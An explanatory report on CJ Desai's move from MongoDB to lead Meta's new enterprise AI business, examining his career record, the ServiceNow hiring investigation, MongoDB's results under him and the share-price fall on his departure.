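# CJ Desai's Appointment as Meta's Chief Enterprise Platform Officer

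## What Meta announced on 28 September 2026

On 28 September 2026 Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that Chirantan "CJ" Desai would join it as chief enterprise platform officer. Desai came from MongoDB, a database software company in New York, where he had been president and chief executive for about 11 months. He was hired to run Meta Enterprise Platform, a business that Meta started the same day to sell its artificial intelligence (AI) to businesses and software developers. He reports to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive.

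The post was new, Varghese and Singh (2026) reported for Reuters that morning in *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push*. Desai had spent most of the previous decade at companies that sell software and online services to organisations, first ServiceNow, then Cloudflare, then MongoDB. MongoDB brought back his predecessor, Dev Ittycheria, as interim chief executive. MongoDB's shares fell more than 18% that day, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta hires MongoDB CEO CJ Desai to lead new enterprise AI business*.

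### Selling advertisements and selling software

Meta gives away most of its services and charges advertisers to reach their users. In the second quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $59.4 billion of the company's $60.8 billion revenue, or about 98%. The remaining $1.4 billion came from everything else Meta sells, including virtual-reality headsets and paid messaging for businesses.

Meta sells these advertisements by auction, mostly without human negotiation. Advertisers, from bakeries to car makers, open an account online, set a budget, and choose whom they want to reach and what they want those people to do. Each time an advertising space opens on someone's screen, Meta's software chooses a winner based on how much each advertiser will pay, how likely the person is to respond and how good it judges the advertisement to be. Prices therefore change with competition and results, and advertisers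 who dislike the price can stop buying the next day. The average price per advertisement rose 14% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind* (Estrada, 2026).

Enterprise software, such as payroll systems and customer databases, is sold to organisations for their own operations, usually under contract and with support. In a large organisation, several groups have a say in the purchase: the department that will use the product, the technology staff who must connect it to older systems, the security staff who want to know where the data goes, the lawyers, and a purchasing office that negotiates the price. The process can take months. The contract often runs for a year or more and typically covers how reliable the service must be, how quickly the seller must answer calls for help, and who pays if data leaks. In return, the seller gets predictable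 income and a customer that has rebuilt its daily work around the product and will find it costly to leave.

"Go-to-market" is the industry term for the work of bringing a product to its buyers, including sales, partnerships with other firms, pricing and support. Meta already does a great deal of this work for advertising, but its advertising staff deal mainly with marketing departments and their agencies. The people who approve contracts for programming tools usually work in a different part of the customer's organisation.

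Under the new arrangement, Meta proposes to sell the use of its AI models. A model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, code and other data to produce answers, documents or computer code on request. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a flight, booking it and emailing the itinerary. An application programming interface, or API, lets one program use another. For instance, an insurer's programmers could write claims software that sends each incoming letter to Meta's computers through an API and gets back a summary, without the insurer's staff opening a Meta app.

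Meta uses the name Muse for several of these things. Muse by itself is the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026 for jobs such as shopping, booking travel and sending emails. Muse Spark and Muse Wonder are models.

### The texts of the day

Meta published *Launching Meta Enterprise Platform* in its newsroom at 8:36 a.m. New York time, a little under an hour before the stock market opened. Meta (2026) wrote that it was starting the business "to help businesses use AI to grow" and that Desai "will join" as Chief Enterprise Platform Officer. It did not promise that customers could sign a contract that day. More than three weeks later, Estrada still described the news as "plans to launch" the platform and wrote that Meta had hired Desai to build it out.

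Some coverage shortened Desai's title, chief enterprise platform officer. Sunil (2026), in *Zuckerberg touts 'significant' AI opportunities as Meta launches enterprise platform*, called Desai "chief platform officer". Without "enterprise", the title suggests that Desai is in charge of Meta's main platforms, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which other executives run.

Zuckerberg made a larger claim in a post on X, calling Meta Enterprise Platform "the next major pillar of our business" (quoted in *"Next major pillar": Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform*, Dina, 2026). Nearly all of Meta's revenue has come from advertising. To bring in a tenth of what advertising earned in the second quarter of 2026, the new business would need about $5.9 billion in a quarter, more than four times what Meta then earned from everything else. Zuckerberg gave no sum or date, so nobody could later use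 the post to show that he had missed a target. He did publicly commit to treating the business as a priority, which has some value to staff and customers wondering whether Meta will persist with it.

Zuckerberg went on to list strengths that, in his view, few other companies have: advanced models, leading agents, large-scale infrastructure and years of close work with many businesses. Google could make the same list. He then wrote that Meta would begin with four products: the Muse agent; Meta Business Agent, a chatbot that answers a business's customers on WhatsApp and Meta's other messaging services; the Muse API, which developers pay to use so that they can build Meta's models into their own programs; and Muse Code, an agent for programming. As Sunil quotes the passage, Zuckerberg put "initially" before the list and "and more" after it, which left him free to add products or change the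 emphasis.

Desai wrote on LinkedIn that "Meta has a rare advantage in this transition." He attributed the advantage partly to Meta's technology and partly to its reach. By Dina's account of the post, Meta already has millions of advertisers and serves hundreds of millions of businesses. Praise for an employer on the day of the hire is weak evidence, but if the figures are right, most of these businesses use Meta's free pages and messaging accounts and don't buy advertising. A shop that answers its customers on WhatsApp is an obvious prospect for a WhatsApp chatbot, though it may not be willing to pay for one. A shop with no programmers has no use for Muse Code or an API.

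In a separate statement, Desai came closest to describing his job when he said the business would focus on "turning its AI stack into products and services that companies can deploy". A stack is a set of technologies that build on one another, in this case the data centers, the models that run in them and the agents that use the models. His wording suggests that much of this work is still to be done. Deutscher also quotes him as saying that Meta had built security and privacy into its enterprise products from the outset. This was his firmest claim, because a customer's security staff can test it. Deutscher mentions a related feature, Muse Confidential VM, which Meta planned to release later in 2026. It is meant to isolate a customer's copy of Muse so thoroughly that Meta itself cannot see the contents.

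MongoDB's release was drier and committed the company to more. *MongoDB CEO Desai Leaves For New Position At Meta* (Whiting, 2026) reports that the company named Ittycheria interim president and chief executive, effective immediately, and said its board had begun looking for a permanent chief and had retained a search firm. MongoDB also reaffirmed its guidance for the third quarter and full year of fiscal 2027, a forecast of its own results that it had issued on 1 September. The board's chairman, Tom Killalea, called the business strong, but the guidance is better evidence, because a chairman would be expected to say that, while investors can check a forecast against the accounts within months and a company that reaffirmed one it knew to be wrong would invite shareholder lawsuits.

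### What the companies left out

Meta had shared few details, Deutscher noted on the day. In the passages that reporters quoted, neither the company nor Zuckerberg nor Desai gave:

- prices, or a date from which businesses could buy under the new arrangement
- the name of any customer
- a revenue target
- the number of people who would work in the business
- Desai's starting date or his pay

Zuckerberg and Desai were also vague about the size of customer they had in mind. "Enterprise" in software usually means a large organisation, but Zuckerberg wrote of "businesses and developers" and Desai of organisations of all sizes. The difference affects how Meta would sell and support its products. A large bank expects to negotiate and to have a named person to call when something breaks. A restaurant will sign up on a website, much as it buys advertisements, and Meta already knows how to serve that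 kind of customer.

Some of the omissions are ordinary. Few companies publish a revenue target when they launch a business, because investors would hold them to it. The lack of a named customer is a little more significant. Sellers of enterprise software like to present early customers at a launch, since cautious buyers want to know that a similar company already uses the product. Most likely, Meta announced the business once it had a leader for it, before it had much else to show.

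Meta provided some of the missing information about pricing on 21 October 2026, when Susan Li, its chief financial officer, spoke to investors about the third quarter. According to Estrada's account of the call, Meta aims to charge through subscriptions, API usage fees and messaging, among other ways. The account doesn't show how much customers would pay. Li said the opportunity would develop "over multiple years", but gave no revenue target in the remarks that Estrada reported.

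The written results were less informative about the business. *Meta Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results* (Meta, 2026) led with a quotation from Zuckerberg about the quarter's milestones. He named the Muse agent and Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's first frontier model, meaning one that ranks with the most capable of its time, but he did not mention Meta Enterprise Platform. The omission reveals little, because the business launched two days before the quarter ended on 30 September and could hardly have contributed to it.

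Meta's last company-wide headcount before the announcement was 75,472 on 30 June, according to *Meta Reports Second Quarter 2026 Results* (Meta, 2026). That figure still included about 8,000 people affected by job cuts in May, most of whom were due to leave the count by the end of September. Desai is therefore joining a company that has just cut its workforce by roughly a tenth. He might build his organisation from new recruits, people already working on Muse Code and Meta Business Agent, or both, but Meta did not specify the mix in its quoted statements.

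Desai most likely started at Meta between 28 September and 23 November 2026. Meta wrote only that he "will join", whereas *MongoDB Announces Leadership Transition* (MongoDB, 2025), published on 3 November 2025, gave 10 November as the date his appointment there would take effect. Desai had given up the top post at MongoDB by 28 September, because Ittycheria's return took effect at once. By 23 November he appeared with his full title in Meta's *Media Gallery*, the company's public list of its executives, though a company can add a new executive to such a page before the first day of work.

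Neither Meta's announcement nor Li's reported remarks included a figure for Desai's pay. American listed companies must disclose the pay of their chief executive, finance chief and three other best-paid executive officers in the proxy statement they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Meta would have to include Desai's 2026 pay there only if it counts him as an executive officer and he ranks among those three.

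### Rank, authority and money

Meta has put Desai in charge of a named business, reporting only to Zuckerberg, and placed him on the same public list as its chief product officer, Chris Cox, and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. The announcement is good evidence of Desai's formal rank and of what Meta intends, because Meta controls both and would gain nothing by misstating a title.

It is harder to know how much Desai can decide, because much of what he is to sell depends on work that, judging by their titles, other people on that list direct. Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer, and Santosh Janardhan is head of infrastructure. Kunal Shah heads WhatsApp, where Meta Business Agent chats with customers, and Nicola Mendelsohn heads the Global Business Group, which manages Meta's relations with advertisers. A large customer might want a change to a model, or a guaranteed share of computing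 power when the consumer version of Muse needs it too. The announcement did not settle whether Desai could order this himself or would have to ask a colleague, and then Zuckerberg if the colleague refused. Companies seldom publish such arrangements, and outsiders tend to learn of them later from reorganisations and departures.

It is equally unclear how much Meta will spend on the business. Meta expected to make capital expenditures of between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, according to Estrada. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, at Meta chiefly data centers and chips. The same data centers can run the advertising system, the consumer agent and anything that Desai sells, so his share can't be worked out from the total. Capital expenditure also excludes salespeople and support staff, who account for much of the cost of selling enterprise software. Li gave investors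 no budget, but said Meta would expand its investment as it saw "demonstrated customer demand" and evidence that the products suit the market. Taken at face value, this means Desai has to win customers before he gets most of the money, which is awkward because enterprise software companies normally hire salespeople first.

Li's rule also bears on demand, since a seller's own announcement is very weak evidence of it. Zuckerberg and Desai described what Meta has to offer, but neither cited an order. Three weeks later, Meta's finance chief still described customer demand as something the business had to demonstrate.

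## Desai's career before MongoDB

Desai worked for 30 years at companies that sell technology to other organisations before becoming a chief executive for the first time, at MongoDB in November 2025. For most of that time he ran products, deciding what to build and managing the engineers who built it.

### Illinois, Oracle, Symantec and EMC

Desai earned master's degrees in computer science and business administration from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, both in 1995. He told San Miguel (2026) in *From CS 411 to CEO*, a profile for the university's computing school, that he was short of money as a student. Paul Handler, a physics professor, gave him a research job that covered the tuition for both degrees. In The News-Gazette's *Chirantan ‘CJ' Desai*, Desai recalls meeting Handler in the autumn of 1993 and working on a long-range climate model whose forecasts many large companies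 used. After taking a course on database systems, he knew what he wanted to do next.

Oracle, then the leading database company, recruited Desai before he had completed his degrees, and he stayed for more than seven years. *Chirantan "CJ" Desai*, a biography that the financial-data company MSCI published after he joined its board in March 2024, describes him as a key member of the team that launched Oracle's first cloud service. MongoDB repeated this description in 2025. Neither company explained what he did on the team, so it is hard to judge how much credit he deserves. Two online profiles, Stackforce's *Chirantan "CJ" Desai* and The Org's *Chirantan Desai*, also list a job after Oracle at a software company called Pivotal Corporation, which the official biographies leave out.

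In November 2004 Desai joined Symantec, which sold antivirus and other security software and, from 2005, software for storing and backing up data. From May 2011 to May 2012 he was general manager of its Endpoint and Mobility Group. "Endpoints" are the laptops, phones and other devices that a customer's staff use for work, and attackers often get into a company's network through them. In January 2013 he became executive vice president of information management, Symantec's storage and backup business. He left that September.

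His next employer, EMC, sold data-storage equipment, mainly to large organisations. Desai was president of its Emerging Technologies Division from September 2014 until December 2016, three months after Dell bought the company. According to the Siebel School of Computing and Data Science's *Chirantan "CJ" Desai*, a profile for a 2024 alumni award, he was fully responsible for the revenue and costs of the division's products and concentrated on starting and expanding new businesses. Of his jobs before MongoDB, this one looks most like the post at Meta, because he was building up newer products inside a much bigger company that made most of its money from other businesses. The profile gives no sales figures for the division, so it is little evidence of how well he did.

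### What he ran at ServiceNow

ServiceNow, in Santa Clara, California, sells software that routes and automates requests inside an organisation. If a hospital nurse's laptop breaks, for example, the nurse fills in a form, and the software opens a record, sends it to the right technician, reminds the technician if the deadline passes and shows the nurse the repair's progress. The software can also manage longer processes. When the hospital hires a doctor, a single request can prompt the technology staff to create an account, the security desk to issue a badge and the payroll office to add the doctor's name, each at the right time. Customers pay by subscription, and many come to run much of their internal administration with the software.

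Desai joined ServiceNow as chief product officer in December 2016, around the time that its founder, Fred Luddy, retired from day-to-day work. The company added engineering to his title in March 2021, made him chief operating officer in January 2022 and made him president as well a year later. According to the Siebel School's profile, by 2024 he oversaw products, engineering, cloud infrastructure, interface design and customer success, whose staff help existing customers get enough use out of a product to renew their contracts. The profile doesn't mention sales.

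*ServiceNow's Chicago Opening Lifts Tech Sector* (Mercer, 2018) describes Desai as one of the key people behind ServiceNow's new engineering center in Chicago for 150 staff, which he wanted partly so that the company could recruit Illinois graduates.

Near the end of Desai's time at ServiceNow, the company began selling Now Assist, a set of features built on AI models. ServiceNow (2024) reported that it closed 11 Now Assist deals worth more than $1 million each in the second quarter of 2024. This is among the more useful facts for assessing the Meta appointment, because it shows that large organisations paid substantial sums for AI products developed under him. Many of them were already ServiceNow customers, though, and it is easier to sell a new feature for software a company already uses than to make the sale Meta has to make.

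### Testing the growth claim

When MongoDB hired Desai, it credited him with having "helped organically scale" ServiceNow from $1.5 billion to over $10 billion in annualized revenue. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so the claim is easy to check. ServiceNow (2017) reported revenue of $385.7 million for the last quarter of 2016, when Desai arrived. Four such quarters would bring in $1.54 billion. In the second quarter of 2024, the last he completed, revenue was $2,627 million, which comes to $10.5 billion a year. Both of MongoDB's figures are therefore right. Revenue grew nearly sevenfold in seven and a half years, or by about 29% a year. (MongoDB's rounded figures, spread over his 7.6 years at the company, give 28%.)

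Desai's biography on MongoDB's *Leadership* page omits "annualized" and says revenue grew to more than $10 billion. This is a slight overstatement, because ServiceNow's first full year above $10 billion was 2024, and he left soon after the middle of that year.

The claim that ServiceNow grew "organically", meaning without buying other companies for their revenue, is reasonably accurate. The company made some acquisitions in those years, such as the German search-technology firm Raytion in July 2024, but it avoided big mergers until 2025, when it spent at least $12 billion on acquisitions and investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *ServiceNow $12 Billion Deal Spree Is ‘Deja Vu’ of CEO’s SAP Days* (2025).

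It is much harder to say how much of the growth was Desai's doing. ServiceNow gets nearly all its revenue from subscriptions, and these were growing quickly before he could have influenced them:

| Quarter | Subscription revenue | Growth in a year | Chief executive | Desai's post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2016 | $345 million | 41% | Frank Slootman | Chief product officer, from December |
| Q4 2017 | $497 million | 44% | John Donahoe | Chief product officer |
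| Q4 2018 | $666 million | 33% | John Donahoe | Chief product officer |
| Q2 2024 | $2,542 million | 23% | Bill McDermott | President and chief operating officer |
| Q4 2025 | $3,466 million | 21% | Bill McDermott | None (left July 2024) |

ServiceNow's growth slowed as the company got bigger, which is normal, and barely changed after Desai left. The company still reported 21% growth at the end of 2025. That doesn't prove it could have done without him, because customers in 2025 were partly paying for products his teams had built.

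Desai worked under three chief executives, each of whom had the final say on strategy and budgets. ServiceNow (2017) announced that Donahoe, who had run eBay, would take over from Slootman in April 2017. McDermott came from the German software company SAP and became chief executive in November 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *ServiceNow CEO McDermott Extends Contract Through 2030* (2025). New chief executives often replace the senior people they inherit, so it counts somewhat in Desai's favour that Donahoe and McDermott both kept him and that he rose three times under McDermott.

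The market was growing too. Workday (2017), which sells finance and personnel software to large organisations, reported revenue of $436.7 million for the quarter ending in January 2017, up 35% from a year earlier. ServiceNow's total revenue was also growing 35% a year, from a similar base. Large organisations were replacing software on their own computers with subscription services, and good products of many kinds sold well. Workday's growth later fell behind ServiceNow's, so the market can't fully explain ServiceNow's growth.

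Selling was a large part of it. At the end of 2017, 500 customers were each paying more than $1 million a year, according to ServiceNow (2018). ServiceNow counted 678 such customers a year later, and by June 2024 there were 1,988. Winning contracts of that size takes salespeople, and the workforce grew from about 6,200 in early 2018, by Mercer's figure, to more than 20,500 a few years later, according to a company profile attached to a ServiceNow release (2022).

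Erica Volini, MongoDB's chief customer officer, also came from ServiceNow, where she designed a system for working through partner companies. Her biography on MongoDB's executive page calls that system a primary driver of ServiceNow's growth from $5 billion to over $10 billion, which is more than half of the increase that Desai's biography says he helped bring about. Both accounts can be true, since growth depends on both products and sales. A cautious reader would credit Desai with running product development competently, and perhaps very well, at one of the fastest-growing large software companies of the period.

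### How he left ServiceNow

On 24 July 2024, ServiceNow announced with its quarterly results that Desai had agreed to resign from all his positions immediately. The resignation followed an internal investigation into the hiring of Raj Iyer. ServiceNow filed its *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice of important events that American companies send to the stock-market regulator, at 4:15 that afternoon.

Iyer had been the U.S. Army's chief information officer, in charge of its computing, since November 2020. In March 2023 he joined ServiceNow to lead its work with governments. Three months earlier, the Army had awarded a five-year, $432 million contract for ServiceNow licences to Carahsoft, which resells software to government agencies, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. The Army awarded it without competing bids and said that senior leaders in Iyer's office took part. It hurried the deal through before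 the end of the year, saying it did so to get a lower price.

When a supplier hires an official so soon after a sale, people may suspect that the job was a reward. Federal rules address part of this problem by restricting what former officials may do. Dan Meyer, an employment lawyer, told Stars and Stripes that they may not deal with their old agency for a year and may never work on matters in which they made substantial decisions.

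About a year after Iyer's arrival, ServiceNow received an internal complaint about his hiring and about possible compliance problems in the procurement of one government contract. The company investigated with outside lawyers and informed the Justice Department, the Defense Department's inspector general and the Army office that can bar companies from its contracts.

In a release on 24 July 2024, ServiceNow said its board had determined that company policy "was violated" in hiring the former Army official, but did not specify who violated it. In its annual report of 29 January 2026, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, the company said that its president and chief operating officer (Desai) and the person hired (Iyer) had both violated its policy "regarding a possible conflict" relating to the hiring.

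Neither document explains what Desai did or failed to do, and neither accuses him of breaking the law or influencing the Army's purchase. ServiceNow didn't name the contract in the complaint. Its spokeswoman told Stars and Stripes that the contract consolidated several others, which fits the $432 million deal, so the press probably identified the right one.

Desai cooperated fully and maintained that he had not intentionally violated the policy, according to a ServiceNow filing quoted in *ServiceNow*, a report on his departure in the trade magazine CRN. This leaves open whether he accepted that a violation had occurred. He did not answer CRN's request for comment. In his LinkedIn farewell, as CRN quotes it, he looked back on nearly eight years and 16 major releases and said it was time for a new challenge, without mentioning the investigation. Iyer, who also left, denied any wrongdoing and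 told Stars and Stripes that his resignation was voluntary.

ServiceNow's finance chief, Gina Mastantuono, told investors the company did not expect to have to unwind any federal business, according to Washington Technology's *ServiceNow parts with president and public sector head after internal probe* (2024). McDermott called the matter an isolated incident and said ServiceNow was tightening its hiring procedures.

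The Justice Department opened its own investigation. In the January 2026 report, ServiceNow wrote that the department had required it to hand over documents and that it could not predict the outcome. The open investigation leaves this part of Desai's record unresolved, although it isn't a finding against anyone. It could come up again if Meta tries to sell to government agencies. Cloudflare and MongoDB both hired him after the board's finding was public, and MongoDB's chairman said its directors supported him unanimously. Both companies presumably asked him about it and were satisfied with his answer.

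### Thirteen months at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2024) named Desai president of product and engineering on 10 October 2024, eleven weeks after he left ServiceNow. Cloudflare, based in San Francisco, runs a worldwide network of data centers that handles traffic between websites and their visitors. The network stores copies of web pages close to visitors so that pages load faster, and it blocks attacks before they reach the site. Developers can also run their own programs on it.

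Cloudflare wanted Desai to help it reach $5 billion in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions. Its shares rose more than 9% on the day of the announcement, according to Stocktwits' *Cloudflare Stock Leaps After ServiceNow Exec Joins As Product Head* (2024). Investors evidently thought well of him less than three months after ServiceNow published its board's finding, though the rise reflects only what they expected him to do at Cloudflare. As at ServiceNow, he was mainly responsible for products. Cloudflare had appointed Mark Anderson as president of revenue eight months earlier.

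Desai left Cloudflare for MongoDB in November 2025. MongoDB said in its announcement that he had driven Cloudflare's product strategy "during a period of strong revenue growth and stock performance", but did not claim that he caused either. His thirteen months at Cloudflare were too short to tell whether he did. A large software product can easily take longer than that to plan, build and sell, so much of what Cloudflare sold in 2025 must have been under way before he arrived.

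### How the record fits the Meta post

Desai's experience best suits Meta's aim of selling to large organisations. He spent most of two decades building products for such customers, and his work at ServiceNow had much in common with what AI agents do. An agent that resets a password or orders a laptop has to follow the same permissions and approvals that ServiceNow's software handles. His time at Symantec and Cloudflare should help him work with customers' security staff. He also knows infrastructure from EMC, Cloudflare and ServiceNow's own cloud, although another executive runs Meta's data centers.

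Desai has much less background in building AI models. None of these companies was mainly in the business of training them, and the official accounts of his career describe no post in which that was his main job. The Org lists AI research among his responsibilities at ServiceNow, but customers there could connect the AI models they chose, so the company's sales didn't depend on having the best one. Meta's own models, by contrast, are a large part of what he has to sell there.

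Desai has also never worked in advertising, and he is not known to have run consumer products. Symantec sold Norton antivirus software to households, but through a separate division from his. Among Meta's first four products, this matters less for Muse Code and the Muse API, whose likely buyers are programmers and technology departments, customers he knows well. It matters more for Meta Business Agent, because many of its likely users are small shops, which are further from his experience.

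A less obvious gap in Desai's experience is sales. His jobs before MongoDB mostly involved deciding what to build, except at EMC, where he was responsible for a division's revenue. Meta's salespeople mainly know advertising, so one of his first important decisions will probably be whom to hire to sell software.

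## MongoDB under Desai and after his exit

At MongoDB, Desai ran the sales force as well as the products. His 11 months there are the most recent evidence of how he performs, though that is a short time in a subscription business.

### What MongoDB sells and why the board chose Desai

A database stores a program's records, such as an online shop's products, customers and orders. Traditional databases keep records in tables with fixed columns, which is awkward when records need different details, such as size for shoes and memory for laptops. MongoDB's software keeps each record as a separate "document" with whatever fields it needs, so programmers can add a field for laptops without changing the shoe records. Customers can run the software on their own computers, usually under a subscription called Enterprise Advanced, or rent it as a cloud service called Atlas, for which MongoDB charges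 largely by use. MongoDB (2025) reported that Atlas brought in 75% of revenue in the quarter to 31 October 2025, the last before Desai arrived.

Dev Ittycheria had run MongoDB since September 2014, when its annual revenue was about $35 million. Revenue had reached $2.3 billion by the time he retired, according to The Stack's *MongoDB CEO Dev Ittycheria resigns after a rip-roaring 11-year run*. (Whiting gives the start year as 2024, evidently a slip for 2014.) Invezz's *MongoDB shares climb on leadership change, strong Q3 outlook* quotes Ittycheria as saying that after talking to his family and the board, he realized he "couldn't commit to another five years as CEO". The board presumably hoped his successor would stay about that long.

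The board worked with a search firm and wanted someone with deep experience of cloud infrastructure, AI, enterprise software and product innovation. Desai's jobs at ServiceNow and Cloudflare covered all of these. In MongoDB's announcement, Killalea, the chairman, singled out Desai's "early deployment of AI in the enterprise". The shares jumped 9% on the news, according to Stocktwits' *MongoDB Names Cloudflare's Chirantan Desai As New CEO, Stock Jumps 9%*. Some of that rise had nothing to do with Desai, because MongoDB also said in the announcement that its latest quarterly results would beat guidance.

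### Eleven months of results

MongoDB's financial year ends on 31 January. The table compares the last quarter before Desai with the two full quarters he led and the quarter in which he left.

| Quarter ended | Revenue | Growth in a year | Atlas growth | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | $628.3 million | 19% | 30% | Ittycheria |
| 30 April 2026 | $687.6 million | 25% | over 29% | Desai |
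| 31 July 2026 | $771.8 million | 30% | about 29% | Desai |
| 31 October 2026 | $781.7 million | 24% | 29% | Desai, then Ittycheria from 28 September |

Total revenue growth rose from 19% to 30% in nine months, and Desai called the July figure the highest in several years. The acceleration came almost entirely from outside Atlas, which was already growing at 30% before he arrived. In Ittycheria's last full quarter, non-Atlas revenue must have shrunk by around 5%, judging by Atlas's growth and share of the total. Under Desai, "Enterprise Advanced and other" revenue grew by more than 13% in the quarter to April, according to MongoDB (2026), and by about 36% in the quarter to July.

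This kind of revenue is uneven. When a customer signs a contract to run software on its own computers, the seller normally counts part of the contract's value at once, so a few large contracts can lift a single quarter. MongoDB seems to have signed many large contracts. In its results of 1 September, MongoDB (2026) reported $1.52 billion in longer contracts that it had yet to fulfil, up 91% in a year. This is the best evidence among the figures from Desai's tenure that large organisations were willing to commit to a company he ran.

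MongoDB also made an operating profit of $28.4 million in the quarter to July, after a loss of $65.3 million a year earlier. Revenue grew 30%, while spending on sales and marketing grew less than 4%. Ittycheria had started this improvement, however. In the quarter before he retired, the company was already reporting better margins than it had planned.

Desai also changed MongoDB's senior leadership. Cedric Pech, who led sales as president of field operations, gave notice in February 2026, according to a company filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. In March, MongoDB (2026) announced that Desai had hired Ryan Mac Ban as chief revenue officer to run global sales from 27 April, soon after appointing Erica Volini as chief customer officer. A month later, MongoDB (2026) announced two chief product officers, Pablo Stern for AI and new products and Ben Cefalo for the core database. Choosing a head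 of sales was useful preparation for Meta, but Desai left five months after Mac Ban started, too soon to see whether the choice had worked.

### What Desai said about databases and AI

MongoDB tells investors that companies will need databases that can supply AI models with current information quickly and accurately. A model's training data can't include a flight booked this morning, so an airline's rebooking chatbot needs a program to fetch the passenger's booking, the seats still free and the relevant rules, and pass them to the model with the passenger's question. On a call in December 2025, MongoDB's management argued that AI programs need a company's live operational data as well as its private information, according to a Chinese summary in Statementdog's *MongoDB Inc (MDB) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

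Much of the product work under Desai supported this idea. A passenger who asks about bringing a cello needs the rule on musical instruments, which may not contain the word "cello". Vector search can find that rule because it turns each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It turns the question into an embedding too and looks for the closest matches, which a second model can then rerank by relevance. By September 2026 MongoDB had made vector search generally available to customers who run its software on their own computers, and Atlas could create the embeddings automatically. The models came from Voyage AI, which MongoDB had bought in early 2025, before Desai joined, so he was speeding up a plan he had inherited.

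MongoDB also launched a hosted service that connects coding agents to a customer's live data in Atlas. It named Claude Code, Codex, Grok Build and Devin, but not Muse Code, the agent Desai now has to sell.

With his last results, Desai described MongoDB as "emerging as the intelligent data platform for the AI era". He was more restrained about current sales, crediting the quarter to "core enterprise workloads and early momentum with AI use cases" without saying how much came from AI. Nine months earlier, management had told investors that most of its customers' AI projects were still pilots. Desai therefore goes to Meta having seen large organisations adopt AI slowly while he was at MongoDB, which has more than 70,000 customers.

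### The terms of the exit

Desai's resignation took effect immediately on Monday 28 September 2026, one day before MongoDB's annual investor day, when its executives were due to present their strategy. The alternatives were worse, even though the timing looks careless. If the board knew Desai was about to leave, it could hardly let him present long-term plans to shareholders, and cancelling the event without giving a reason would also have alarmed them.

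He gave up a good deal of money by leaving when he did. On the day he started, MongoDB granted him 44,096 restricted stock units, each of which would become a share if he was still employed when it vested. They were to vest in eight equal quarterly instalments from April 2026, and he left three days before the third. The six remaining instalments came to 33,072 shares, worth about $13.6 million at the previous Friday's price. Under the terms of the grant, he would lose them all unless the board agreed otherwise. He also had other share awards, so he may have lost more. Companies that recruit senior executives often compensate them for such losses.

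Ittycheria was an easy choice as interim chief executive because he was still on MongoDB's board. His retirement agreement kept him there and paid him $100,000 a year, according to a November 2025 company filing. Desai resigned six weeks before the agreement would have taken Ittycheria off the board on 9 November 2026.

That morning, MongoDB reaffirmed its guidance for revenue of $756 million to $761 million in the quarter to 31 October and $2.99 billion to $3.03 billion in the full year. The quarterly forecast meant year-on-year growth of only 20% to 21%, so MongoDB had warned investors of a sharp slowdown four weeks before they learned that Desai was leaving.

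### The fall in the share price

Press reports put the fall in MongoDB's shares on 28 September at between 18% and 27%, because reporters looked at the price at different times. *MongoDB (NASDAQ:MDB) Shares Gap Down* (Garza, 2026) gives the closing price of $410.44 on the Friday before, as well as the opening and midday prices below. The figure for early trading comes from StockStory's *Why MongoDB (MDB) Stock Is Nosediving* (2026), the low from Dina, the 9:50 price from Whiting, and the later morning figure from Reuters, in *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push*.

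| New York time | Price | Fall since Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Before the market opened | about $319 | 22% |
| Opening, 9:30 a.m. | $311 | 24% |
| Lowest point | about $300 | 27% |
| 9:50 a.m. | about $325 | 21% |
| Later in the morning | about $337 | 18% |
| Around noon | $333 | 19% |

The worst of the fall was brief, and by late morning the shares had settled at 18% or 19% down, consistent with Deutscher's figure of more than 18% for the day. MongoDB had about 80.5 million shares, so its market value fell by roughly $6.3 billion, from about $33 billion on the Friday to $26.8 billion at noon on the Monday. At the lowest share price, the loss was close to $9 billion. The wider market explains very little of the fall, because the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite each fell about 0.8% that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes at 7,681 as Rising Treasury Yields Hit Every Sector* (2026).

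Analysts disagreed about whether the fall was justified. The brokerage Piper Sandler told clients that MongoDB "remains well-positioned strategically" and called the reaction overdone. Bank of America called the timing "clearly negative", and William Blair wrote that the change left "more questions than answers", according to Insider Monkey's *MongoDB (MDB): CEO Exit Puts Strategy Under Scrutiny Ahead of Investor Day*. Both firms still kept their ratings on the shares, and Bank of America left its profit estimates unchanged, though they were less sure about MongoDB's longer-term prospects.

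### What a one-day fall measures

MongoDB's shares fell 19% partly because Desai's departure surprised investors. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, and a sudden fall shows how much new information has lowered those expectations. If investors had expected him to leave, the shares would have fallen earlier and dropped less on the day.

Another part reflects the risk of a bad succession. MongoDB had to find its second new chief executive in a year, and whoever took the job might drop Desai's plans or replace the executives he had just hired. Large customers might also put off big contracts until they knew who was in charge.

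Investors also couldn't tell on the day why Desai had given up $13.6 million in shares to leave after less than a year as chief executive. He had access to figures that shareholders didn't, and may have seen something discouraging. He may equally have received an exceptional offer, so a cautious investor would have allowed for both possibilities.

That doubt was sharper in 2026 because software shares had fallen earlier in the year on fears that AI would replace the products. Dina reports that Business Insider called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's term for software rented over the internet. Many software companies charge for each employee who uses their product, so a customer whose AI agents do the work of ten clerks might cancel ten subscriptions. Coding agents also make it cheaper for customers to write their own programs. Marc Benioff, who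 runs the software company Salesforce, has called the fear "crazy nonsense", although he has an obvious interest in saying so.

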